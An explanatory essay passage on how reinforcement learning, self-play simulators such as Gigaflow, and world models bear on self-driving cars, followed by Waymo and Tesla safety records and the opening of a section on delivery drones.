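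### Why each attempt teaches so little

Suppose a car takes 30 seconds to get through a junction and chooses an action ten times a second. A recording of a human driver supplies 300 actions to copy. A reinforcement learner that gets its reward only at the end takes 300 actions and receives one result. If that result is just success or failure, it contains at most one bit of information, the same as a coin toss, and less when the outcome was easy to guess:

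bits per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A self-driving car learns less from each attempt as it improves. When it fails half the time, each attempt supplies one bit of information. When it fails once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 88 attempts to get one bit, and when it fails once in a million, it needs about 47,000.

The result also doesn't show which action was responsible. A car that hits a cyclist may have braked perfectly in the last second and made its mistake six seconds earlier, when it pulled out. The simplest training method makes all 300 actions less likely, including the good braking, and relies on thousands of other attempts to average out the error. Most systems add a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the remaining reward. If the critic's prediction drops as the car pulls out, training can penalize that action in particular. But the critic has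 to learn from the same experience, and until its predictions are accurate, its errors distort the policy's training.

Designers can also give small rewards along the way, such as for making progress or staying in the lane. These provide much more information per attempt, but they create new ways to earn reward without driving well.

Practising on real roads would also be dangerous. A car that already drove as well as American drivers do would have to cover about 530 million miles to have 1,000 reported crashes to learn from, and each crash would endanger people in and around the car. Nearly all the practice therefore has to happen in simulation.

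### What more practice has done for language models

Language models provide the clearest measurements, because AI companies have greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning recently. A developer takes a model already trained on text and gives it problems with checkable answers, mostly in maths and programming. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. In 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first model of this kind, it published a chart of the model's score in a maths competition against the amount of reinforcement learning.

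Toby Ord, an Oxford University philosopher who also studies how AI scales, analysed the chart in October 2025. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning had raised the score from about 33% to 66%. He estimated that, at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much. Letting the finished model reason for longer produced the same rise with only 100 times more computing at that stage. A later chart, which added o1's successor o3, showed scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

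Ord's figure of 10,000 times is approximate. A straight line through the o1 scores gives about 4,300 times, and one through the later chart gives about 7,400. OpenAI also left the numbers off the computing axis, so Ord had to infer its scale. But the two results are close enough to show steeply diminishing returns.

Ord also estimated that matching the jump between two generations of GPT, each of which had about 100 times more pretraining than the last, would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Companies had already increased reinforcement learning by roughly that much, but they started from so little that the total cost of training at most doubled. Another such increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. The estimate of a million times more reinforcement learning is much less certain than the 10,000, because Ord combined several rough conversion rates to reach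 it.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the curve directly. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips (GPUs) and found that success on new maths problems followed an S-shape:

success rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results over the next 50,000.

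For their best recipe, B was about 2 in one set of experiments. At that steepness, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the compute, far less than Ord's 10,000 times. But Khatri and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, repeatedly on the same 50,000 or so maths problems. Its success rate had a ceiling of about 61%, so even the full possible gain would leave it far from perfect. OpenAI hasn't said which problems it used in o1's reinforcement learning, and harder or more varied ones could require more compute for the same share of the gain.

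For driving, the ceiling matters more than the slope. When B is 2, a model that has already used ten times M has made 99% of its possible gain, and further practice adds almost nothing. Other changes raised the ceiling. In an early comparison, calculating the network's last layer with more decimal places raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A much larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it beat the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Some methods that led early in training finished behind. So if a driving policy stops improving, the cause may be its size, its training recipe or its rounding errors, which more practice would not fix.

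### Learning from old recordings

Companies already own a great deal of recorded experience, and a method that could learn from good and bad driving alike might need few new crashes. Q-learning is the best-known candidate. It trains a network to estimate Q, the total reward a car can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. For each recorded moment, the network learns to match this target:

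target = reward now + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

The constant γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count a little less. Because the target includes the network's own estimate, an error in the estimate for one moment spreads to the estimate for the moment before it. Seohong Park (2025), in *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, argues that these errors accumulate over long sequences and are the main reason the method struggles with long, complex tasks. At ten decisions a second, the consequences of a car pulling out too early can be dozens of steps away.

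More data doesn't necessarily help. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park and colleagues (2025) gave reinforcement learning methods recordings up to 1,000 times larger than usual, and many levelled off well below the best possible performance. They improved substantially when they didn't have to look as many steps ahead. Rybkin and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*. On simulated robot-control tasks, they could predict from small runs how much data and computing value-based methods would need, and extra computing could replace some of the data. Their tasks mostly had frequent rewards, so the two findings are compatible. Driving gives constant feedback about lane-keeping, but the consequences of a bad decision can take a while to arrive.

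### From maths problems to junctions

The results for language models apply only partly to driving. Driving policies probably have ceilings too, because they use closely related training methods. But Ord's exchange rate is a poor guide to driving, because he attributes most of the gain from reinforcement learning to models making better use of long reasoning, and a car often has a fraction of a second to decide. A language model also begins this training with a great deal of knowledge. A short program can mark its maths answers with certainty, whereas to mark a manoeuvre, a simulator has to predict what everyone else on the road would have done.

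In other ways driving is the easier case. A language model may write thousands of words before it receives one score, and each word requires a calculation with billions of parameters. A driving policy with a few million parameters can practise with far less computation and get feedback many times a second. Whether this makes enough practice feasible depends mostly on the simulator.

### A billion miles for under $8,000

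*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a very fast driving simulator built at Apple. One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres (about a billion miles), five times Waymo's driverless total. The run simulates 9,500 years of driving in less than ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At under $5 per million kilometres, the computing costs less than $8,000, not counting salaries or failed runs. At that speed, Gigaflow could simulate 13,300 years, AlphaStar's total, in about two weeks.

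The simulator costs so little to run because it doesn't render images. The policy receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, along with the lanes, road edges and traffic lights. The machine runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and a single network with 6 million parameters controls every road user. Because the policy practises with copies of itself, a method called self-play, the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves.

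The practice would be of little use if every copy drove identically, so the researchers gave each road user its own random mixture of rewards and penalties. Most were fairly careful, some ran red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. A driver couldn't see the others' settings, so it had to learn to cope with all of them. Training also skipped up to 80% of the moments, those where the critic had predicted the outcome well, such as driving along a straight road. Skipping them directly remedies the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng described, at least for events the simulator can produce.

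Some skills appeared only after a great deal of training. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, only those on the right got through, and after 100 billion, all of them merged reliably. A harder test, in which road closures forced three streams of traffic into one, took a trillion steps. A team that stopped after a billion steps might well have concluded that the method couldn't learn to merge.

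The finished policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, although it was trained without any human driving data. One benchmark, Waymax, recreates traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged it at fault in only five. In a long simulation, it averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 kilometres.

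That last comparison favors the software. All the other cars in the long simulation were copies of the same policy with their most cautious settings, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training. The Waymax scenes last only seconds. The policy also never had to tell a child from a postbox in a camera image. Still, a network with only 6 million parameters learned to plan very well within these limits. Like Waymo's experiment with small planners, this suggests that planning among other vehicles doesn't require anything close to Knoche's 32 trillion parameters.

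### What happened when others tried self-play

A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia wanted to use this approach for a real car in their city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two kinds of policy on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. The policies scored about 30 on the main set of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's policy.

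This is a weak test of Gigaflow's claims, because the Tartu policies had 15 to 170 times less experience and about a tenth as many parameters. They also trained on different roads and had no penalty for ignoring a stop sign. The better of the two Tartu policies collided with vehicles and pedestrians roughly as often as Gigaflow's. Much of the difference in score came from wrong turns and broken traffic rules. In preliminary tests, larger networks did hardly any better, which again suggests that size wasn't the main problem.

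The policies' failures are more informative than their scores. In training, they lost reward for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. A policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive round the end of the line. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% of them to this trick. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators used different criteria for running a red light. More training would only have made the policy better at swerving, because the swerve avoided the penalty.

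The policies were also sensitive to how a car handles. Unless the researchers randomly varied the response to steering and acceleration during training, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little, despite decades of simulated practice in a slightly different simulator. A real car on a wet road handles differently from the cars in both simulators.

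Another weakness of self-play is that copies of a policy can develop shared habits that no human would expect. *SPACeR* (2025), a study of how to keep such policies close to human behaviour, calls this divergence one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads. If a policy is rewarded only for arriving safely, driving in reverse may score as well as driving forward. Gigaflow discouraged this with a set of carefully tuned rewards.

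Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found a simpler solution. They trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained their main policy through 63 years of simulated self-play, penalising it for straying too far from what the imitator would do. When tested in traffic that replayed recorded human drivers, the policy caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for self-play without human data and 1.6% for a leading imitation method trained on the full dataset of about 52 days of driving.

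| Experiment | Simulated driving | Human driving | Parameters | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 9,500 years | None | 6 million | Eight GPUs, under 10 days |
| Sisask and colleagues, simpler network | 630 years | None | 596,000 | One GPU, 8–10 days |
| Sisask and colleagues, transformer | 57 years | None | 638,000 | One GPU, 8–10 days |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 63 years | 30 minutes | 650,000 | One consumer GPU, 15 hours |

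So a shortage of recordings of how people drive may be much less of a problem than the companies' huge collections suggest. But the 30-minute figure is a little misleading, because the self-play also started from recorded scenes, which supplied real road layouts and starting positions. A 0.7% collision rate is also still high. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so the rate amounts to about one collision every 21 minutes of driving. The replayed drivers couldn't react to the car, which makes the test harder than real traffic, but that is unlikely to explain a rate this high.

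### Practising with camera images

All these policies received a ready-made list of objects, but a real car has to work from its sensors. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, built a simulator called Gigapixel that draws a simple picture for every driver, with boxes for vehicles and strips for lanes. It can produce about 50,000 pictures a second on one GPU. Even at that speed, training a large network by reinforcement learning directly from the pictures took too much practice to be feasible.

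Instead, they first trained a small teacher by self-play, using the list of objects. A larger student then drove using the pictures and learned to copy what the teacher would have done at each moment. Because the student was driving, it experienced the results of its own mistakes and learned from the teacher how to recover. In a comparison using a simpler network, this method reached a good score with about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from pictures. The teacher still needed 25 billion steps, but each one took little compute.

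To use the student on real images, the researchers retrained only the part that interprets pictures, using real photographs and matching box drawings. On HUGSIM, a simulator built from real scenes, the student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on recordings of human drivers. A simpler version improved much more, from 20.7 to 33.2. The network trained on human driving did better in the most difficult scenes, apparently because it drove fast enough to escape cars programmed to hit it, but when it crashed, it was going nearly three times as fast as the student.

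The student also kept improving with more practice, whereas plain imitation plateaued after about 100 million steps. Naumann and colleagues had found a similar plateau and blamed it partly on the lack of recovery examples. These results support that explanation, since practice with a teacher can supply any number of such examples.

But Gigapixel's boxes can't show debris, strange obstacles, bad weather or poor light, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge. HUGSIM's images are far more realistic, but it runs about 1,000 times slower. Gigapixel is roughly a third as fast per GPU as Gigaflow, so a trillion steps with realistic images might cost around $25 million, not counting the expense of a larger network. This estimate is very rough, but a large company could afford that much, and the teacher-and-student method would need far fewer steps with images.

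Some companies already use self-play. Plus (2026), which makes self-driving software for trucks, advertises that its system practices difficult encounters millions of times this way. A separate safety layer then checks for possible collisions on each path the trained planner proposes. The company published no failure rates with this claim, so it is evidence that the method is used outside the laboratory, but little evidence of how well it works.

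### Practising inside a learned world

Gigaflow contains only what its programmers put into it, whereas a learned world model learns how scenes change from experience, so it can include things nobody has written a rule for. EfficientZero V2 builds such a model while it plays. The model predicts what the program needs to choose a move, such as the coming reward and how promising the next position is, and doesn't have to predict every detail of the screen. The program can learn so much from two hours of play because it rehearses moves in the model.

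Dreamer 4, the Minecraft program, learns a model of the world and then practises inside that model. This suits driving better than trial and error on real roads, because crashes during practice are only simulated. But Minecraft always follows the same rules, and its creatures behave much more simply than pedestrians.

Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, applies the idea to roads. It generates camera images and matching laser readings, so the whole driving system can practise, including the part that recognises objects. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that had learned from a broad range of video. It can therefore depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road, though predicting how the elephant would react to an approaching car is harder than making it look realistic.

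Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice, so a program that rehearses for thousands of years in its own model hasn't become as efficient as a teenager. Gigaflow's 9,500 years of practice are about 4 million times a learner's 20 hours at the wheel, and almost 900 times all the waking hours of a sixteen-year-old. People also rehearse in their heads, but far less. The objection is a good argument against the claim that world models explain how humans learn. It matters much less to a company, because a simulated crash costs a fraction of a cent and hurts nobody.

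A greater worry for the company is that the world model may be wrong about the events that matter. Suppose a fleet has recorded five burst water mains. The model can generate many variations on them, but five examples provide little information about how deep water affects braking or how other drivers react to it. A policy that practised a million times in these scenes would become very good at handling the simulated floods, but might still handle real ones badly.

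Reinforcement learning also tends to find a simulator's errors, as it found the end of the stop line in Tartu. These errors are harder to notice in a learned world. Recordings of careful driving contain almost no collisions, so a model trained on them could come to predict that pedestrians always get out of the way in time, and training in that model would not teach a policy to brake for them.

### Which ingredient is scarce

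Enough computing is already available for planning among other road users. A training run that cost less than a good used car produced the best scores on three benchmarks, and a consumer graphics card was enough for 63 years of self-play. Ordinary driving situations are plentiful too. Gigaflow's maps had only 136 kilometres of road, which its cars covered nearly 12 million times, yet the policy coped with real road layouts it had never seen. Rare encounters between vehicles are also easy to generate, because self-play can produce reckless drivers and traffic jams without recordings of them.

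It is much harder to simulate realistically the odd situations that have troubled Waymo, such as flooded streets, cones across a closed lane or fireworks in a crowd. Gigaflow represents every stationary obstacle as a parked vehicle, so a car never encounters a flood there, however long it practises. A learned world model can generate a flood, but somebody has to check that the water and the people behave as they would in reality.

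That knowledge comes slowly, from driving on real roads. Waymo probably took about seven months to drive its most recent 100 million miles, a distance that Gigaflow simulates in 22 hours. At the human rate, 100 million miles would include about 190 reported crashes, far too few to train a network by trial and error. Engineers could still learn enough from them to find where the simulator is wrong. They can then use cheap computing to turn each real event into thousands of practice runs.

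Realistic unusual situations are therefore the scarcest ingredient in training. They come mainly from real-world feedback, and extra computing helps only once the simulator contains them. A company could measure the shortage by checking whether last year's simulator could have produced the situation behind each serious mistake its cars made on the road in the past year. More practice might have prevented mistakes in situations the simulator could produce, but even a thousand times more practice in that simulator would probably have left the cars just as unprepared for the others.

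## What driverless cars on public roads show

Waymo gets far more feedback from real roads than its American rivals. According to Waymo's safety website, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total six months earlier as 170.7 million, so the fleet was adding nearly 4 million miles a week.

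### The fleets in late 2026

In May Waymo was giving 500,000 rides a week and aimed to pass a million during 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026). In June, after some of its cars drove into closed highway construction zones, it recalled almost 3,900 cars, which ABC7 San Francisco described as nearly the entire US fleet (*Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work*, 2026). In September it opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

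Growth has since been uneven in California, where a state regulator publishes quarterly figures. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 4.08 million rides there from July to September, 3% fewer than in the previous quarter, although September set a monthly record. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles, up 18%, and the share of miles without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas. Waymo still gains experience from empty miles, but there are no passengers who could be hurt, which complicates the safety statistics.

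Tesla's driverless taxis are much newer than the supervised system in its customers' cars, which needs a person ready to take over. The taxis started in Austin in June 2025 with monitors on board. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the monitors seemed to be gone. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* gives the total distance driven unsupervised as 380,000 miles in late July and a million by 3 September. By the end of September it was nearly 2 million (UA.News, *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*), a distance Waymo drives in about half a week.

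In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that the company didn't say whether this included supervised driving. If the total excludes supervised driving, the cars drove four times as far in two months as in the whole period before. That is possible because the fleet was growing fast, and an unofficial tracker put it at more than 1,300 cars. But without knowing how many of the miles were supervised, it is hard to compare the figure with Waymo's.

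Amazon's Zoox also carries passengers without drivers, but the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026) reports that neither Zoox nor Tesla is close to Waymo's scale. The main operators in China are Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide.

### How Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'

Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places as its cars. Its researchers start with police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crowded streets have more crashes. For injury crashes, they also raise the human figure to account for the 32% that people don't report to police.

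On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
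| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Follows from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the driverless car is usually the one in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined reports that every operator of driverless cars must file with the federal government. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. So even a perfect driving policy might not reduce Waymo's injury crashes by much more than half, unless it also made other drivers less likely to run into the car.

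The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes of any severity, against an expected 1,024, which gives an interval of 79% to 85%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage, though both intervals assume that the human benchmark is exact. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference.

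Waymo's advantage has also lasted as the service has grown. Its first comparison of this kind, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes. The fleet has since driven 38 times as far, in more places, and the reduction is still about 80%. This steady result is reassuring about expansion, but it shows no sign of the tenfold improvements in Karpathy's march of nines. Other drivers cause a large share of the crashes, which may hide some progress.

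### Who checked the figures, and what they leave out

Waymo's own researchers did this analysis and wrote the peer-reviewed study whose methods it follows, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Waymo also worked with the insurer Swiss Re to study insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the difference.

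Jang cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, which found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. This reduction is smaller, but the category includes many minor crashes. Waymo's first comparison had the same pattern, with 55% fewer police-reported crashes but 80% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's advantage seems to be greatest for serious crashes. Outsiders can repeat much of the main analysis, because the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its mileage.

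The benchmark is the weakest part of the comparison with human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while its own rates in the two cities are almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.56. The 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on the estimated human crash rate. But that estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion, since Waymo would still have 80% fewer injury crashes if the true human rate there were half as high. Removing the allowance for unreported crashes in every city would lower the overall reduction from 82% to about 74%.

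Driverless cars sometimes travel empty, which also complicates the comparison of injuries. Among crashes that met Jang's severity threshold, 28% of those with driverless cars involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. When the driverless car had someone inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo has a good answer, which is that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbags fell by as much as crashes with injuries. Empty cars also can't explain the 93% fall in crashes that injure pedestrians.

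The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful person. It also doesn't cover driving on freeways or in snow. The 271.3 million miles all come from the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas, and results in newer cities could differ.

Tesla has no comparable record. It said that its unsupervised cars had no notable incidents in the period before its July update, by which point they had driven 380,000 miles. An average driver would have about a 29% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, based on the human crash rate that Waymo uses for Austin. Tesla's claim, even if true, is therefore weak evidence of how safe its cars are.

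### School buses, floods and closed roads

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Waymo robotaxis that drove past such buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Austin's school district had documented 19 cases, including one where a student was still in the road. Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November. By 1 December Austin had issued a 20th citation, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

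Waymo issued a formal recall that month, but the violations continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

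One violation from January shows how hard it is to say what failed. A Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus, and its software sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The worker made the final mistake, but the software had needed help with a question that most learner drivers could have answered themselves.

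The same article describes a crash that month in Santa Monica, where a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit a child who had crossed quickly between queuing cars. She reported minor injuries. The investigators' preliminary account doesn't say whether an attentive human driver would have stopped in time.

The recall over flooded roads reveals more about the software. In April an empty Waymo detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Better sensors would not have helped much, because the car had already detected the hazard. As a temporary fix, Waymo kept its cars away from more of the places and conditions where faster roads might flood. It still had to suspend service in Atlanta in May after another car stopped in floodwater.

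Waymo also gave a cause for the freeway construction failures, which earlier news reports had not. *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, by Jacobs, reports that Waymo said in its filing that cars either failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second problem is an error of judgement that might come from a trained network or from a rule an engineer wrote. Waymo stopped using freeways in May and began to return at the end of July.

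These failures are rare. Waymo says its fleet passes through more than 10,000 construction zones a day, and the 13 known failures happened over about five weeks, so there was roughly one failure for every 30,000 zones. The rate on freeways alone must have been higher, since many of those zones are on city streets. Though rare, the failures at freeway speed were serious enough to stop the service for two months.

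### What supports the driving

Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance to each surface directly, even in the dark. Radar measures distance and speed, and works better in bad weather. Geo News' *Next-gen Waymo robotaxi set for commercial ride-hailing, but first for Waymo employees* reports that the newest version keeps all three types of sensor but uses fewer of them to save money.

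The cars also have detailed maps, which typically record lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. A car with such a map doesn't have to work out the layout of every junction, but it must notice when roadworks have made the map wrong. Waymo plans to map the streets and run tests with specialist drivers before launching in Germany, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In San Diego it started testing with safety drivers in early 2026, then carried employees, and opened to the public in September. That speed is some further evidence against Bouchard's suspicion that every neighbourhood needs a lot of individual work.

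Waymo decides where and when its cars drive, so it can improve safety without improving the driving software. If the software handles flooded roads or freeway construction badly, the company can keep the cars elsewhere until it has a fix. A privately owned car has to handle whatever conditions arise between its owner's home and work.

When a car is unsure, it can contact a remote worker. In California, cars did this 161,824 times between July and September. That is about once every 200 miles, or about 3,400 times over a lifetime's driving. The worker usually supplies information while the car's own software does the driving, so remote assistance can't explain how a Waymo avoids a cyclist who swerves. But it helps keep the service moving, because without it many of those cars would presumably have stayed where they were, safe but blocking traffic.

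The rate of remote assistance per mile was the same in both quarters that Hubbard compared. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but there is no evidence yet that the cars are becoming less dependent on people. Over the same period, reported collisions in California fell from 291 to 201, even though the cars drove more.

### Waymo's choices and Tesla's

Tesla's cars rely mainly on cameras, and the company hopes that one system trained on an enormous amount of driving will work almost anywhere. So far, its driverless service also depends on limits, some of them tighter than Waymo's.

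| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million by June 2026 | Nearly 2 million by September 2026 |
| Where the public can ride with no driver | 14 cities | Parts of six metropolitan areas, all in Texas and Florida |
| Main sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Freeways | In some cities, with a pause in mid-2026 | Mostly avoided |
| Service with a safety driver | None for the public | San Francisco Bay Area |

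In October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five metropolitan areas, about the size of Tesla's entire Houston zone (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, reached a second city in November (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*).

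Waymo's sensors may explain some of its lead. Lidar measures distance directly, whereas a network has to learn to judge distance from a camera's flat image. One kind of sensor can also detect what another misses. If a camera system missed a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, and lidar did so independently at the same rate, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in a million, a gain of three nines with no advance in learning. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same software interprets the data from both sensors, and an object it misreads in one it may also misread in the other.

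Tesla's supporters reply that people drive with their eyes, so cameras must be enough for a sufficiently capable driver. People do drive this way, but nobody knows how capable the driver has to be. Sensors and network size may partly substitute for each other. If so, a car without lidar would need the larger network that Knoche has in mind. This is consistent with Waymo's planning networks, which were small and received a ready-made description of the scene.

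Sensors can't be the whole explanation. Waymo's worst failures of the past year involved what a stop arm means, how dangerous standing water is and what priority a closed lane has, and lidar can't determine any of these. The companies also differ in their maps, history and tolerance for risk. Waymo had already driven 10 million autonomous miles by 2020, five years before Tesla started its taxi service. To measure the effect of the sensors, a company would have to train and test the same system with and without lidar on the same roads.

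### What each side can claim

Supporters of larger networks can point out that Tesla has told owners of cars with its older Hardware 3 computer that the cars can't support unsupervised driving. Tesla also describes version 15 of its software as having roughly ten times more parameters than earlier versions, the increase that Kokotajlo thought was out of reach in 2023. Even if version 15 drives much better, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the larger size helped, because Tesla is making seven sets of improvements to the software at once. And if the new network fits on Hardware 4, the old one used at most about a tenth of the parameters that the computer could hold, so memory can't have been what limited its size, though the computer's speed might have been.

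Knoche attributes Tesla's slow progress to networks that were too small to benefit from so much driving data. That fits this record, but an explanation based on its sensors fits equally well.

Byrnes and Marcus can fairly cite the school buses. A teenager needs to hear the rule on school buses only once, whereas Waymo's cars kept breaking it for months after an update meant to fix the problem. The need for help every 200 miles also suggests that the cars often lack an understanding of their surroundings that people have. But these critics can no longer claim that a taxi needs such an understanding to drive safely through a large part of an American city. Cars without it have done so for years, with fewer injuries than human drivers cause.

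The reliability view has the most support, because Waymo reached this level by adding measurements, maps, restrictions and human advice to existing learning methods. Its success shows that a system can be dependable without learning as efficiently as a person. Nobody outside the company knows how the same policy would perform without those supports, so Waymo's success doesn't show that the learning was good enough on its own.

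The record also doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Waymo's safety figures combine all its software versions, which may differ in their networks, training data and hand-written rules. Crashes are too rare to compare one version with the next, but the cars make about 160,000 requests for remote help in a quarter in California alone, enough to distinguish a change as small as 2% in the rate from chance. If Waymo enlarged its driving network and changed nothing else, including the threshold for requesting help, it could find out within weeks whether the larger network let the cars handle more situations alone.

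## What drone delivery shows

Delivery drones, like driverless taxis, arrived late. In 2013 Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, predicted that drones could be delivering parcels in four or five years. Amazon began delivering by drone to American customers in 2022, in one place in California and one in Texas. A delivery drone flies above the traffic, carries no passengers and can hover while its software computes its next move, so if slow learning had been the main reason for the delays, drones should have arrived well before driverless taxis.

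### The services in late 2026

Four of the main operators are Zipline, an American company; Wing, owned by Waymo's parent company, Alphabet; Amazon's Prime Air; and Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company.

| Operator | Deliveries | Where it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Zipline | 2.5 million by July 2026 | Dallas–Fort Worth and other US areas; Africa |
| Wing | Over 1 million by November 2026 | Six US cities; Australia |
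| Amazon Prime Air | Hundreds of thousands in 2026 | Several US states, including Texas and Michigan |
| Meituan | Over 1 million by June 2026 | Shenzhen, Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Hong Kong, Dubai |

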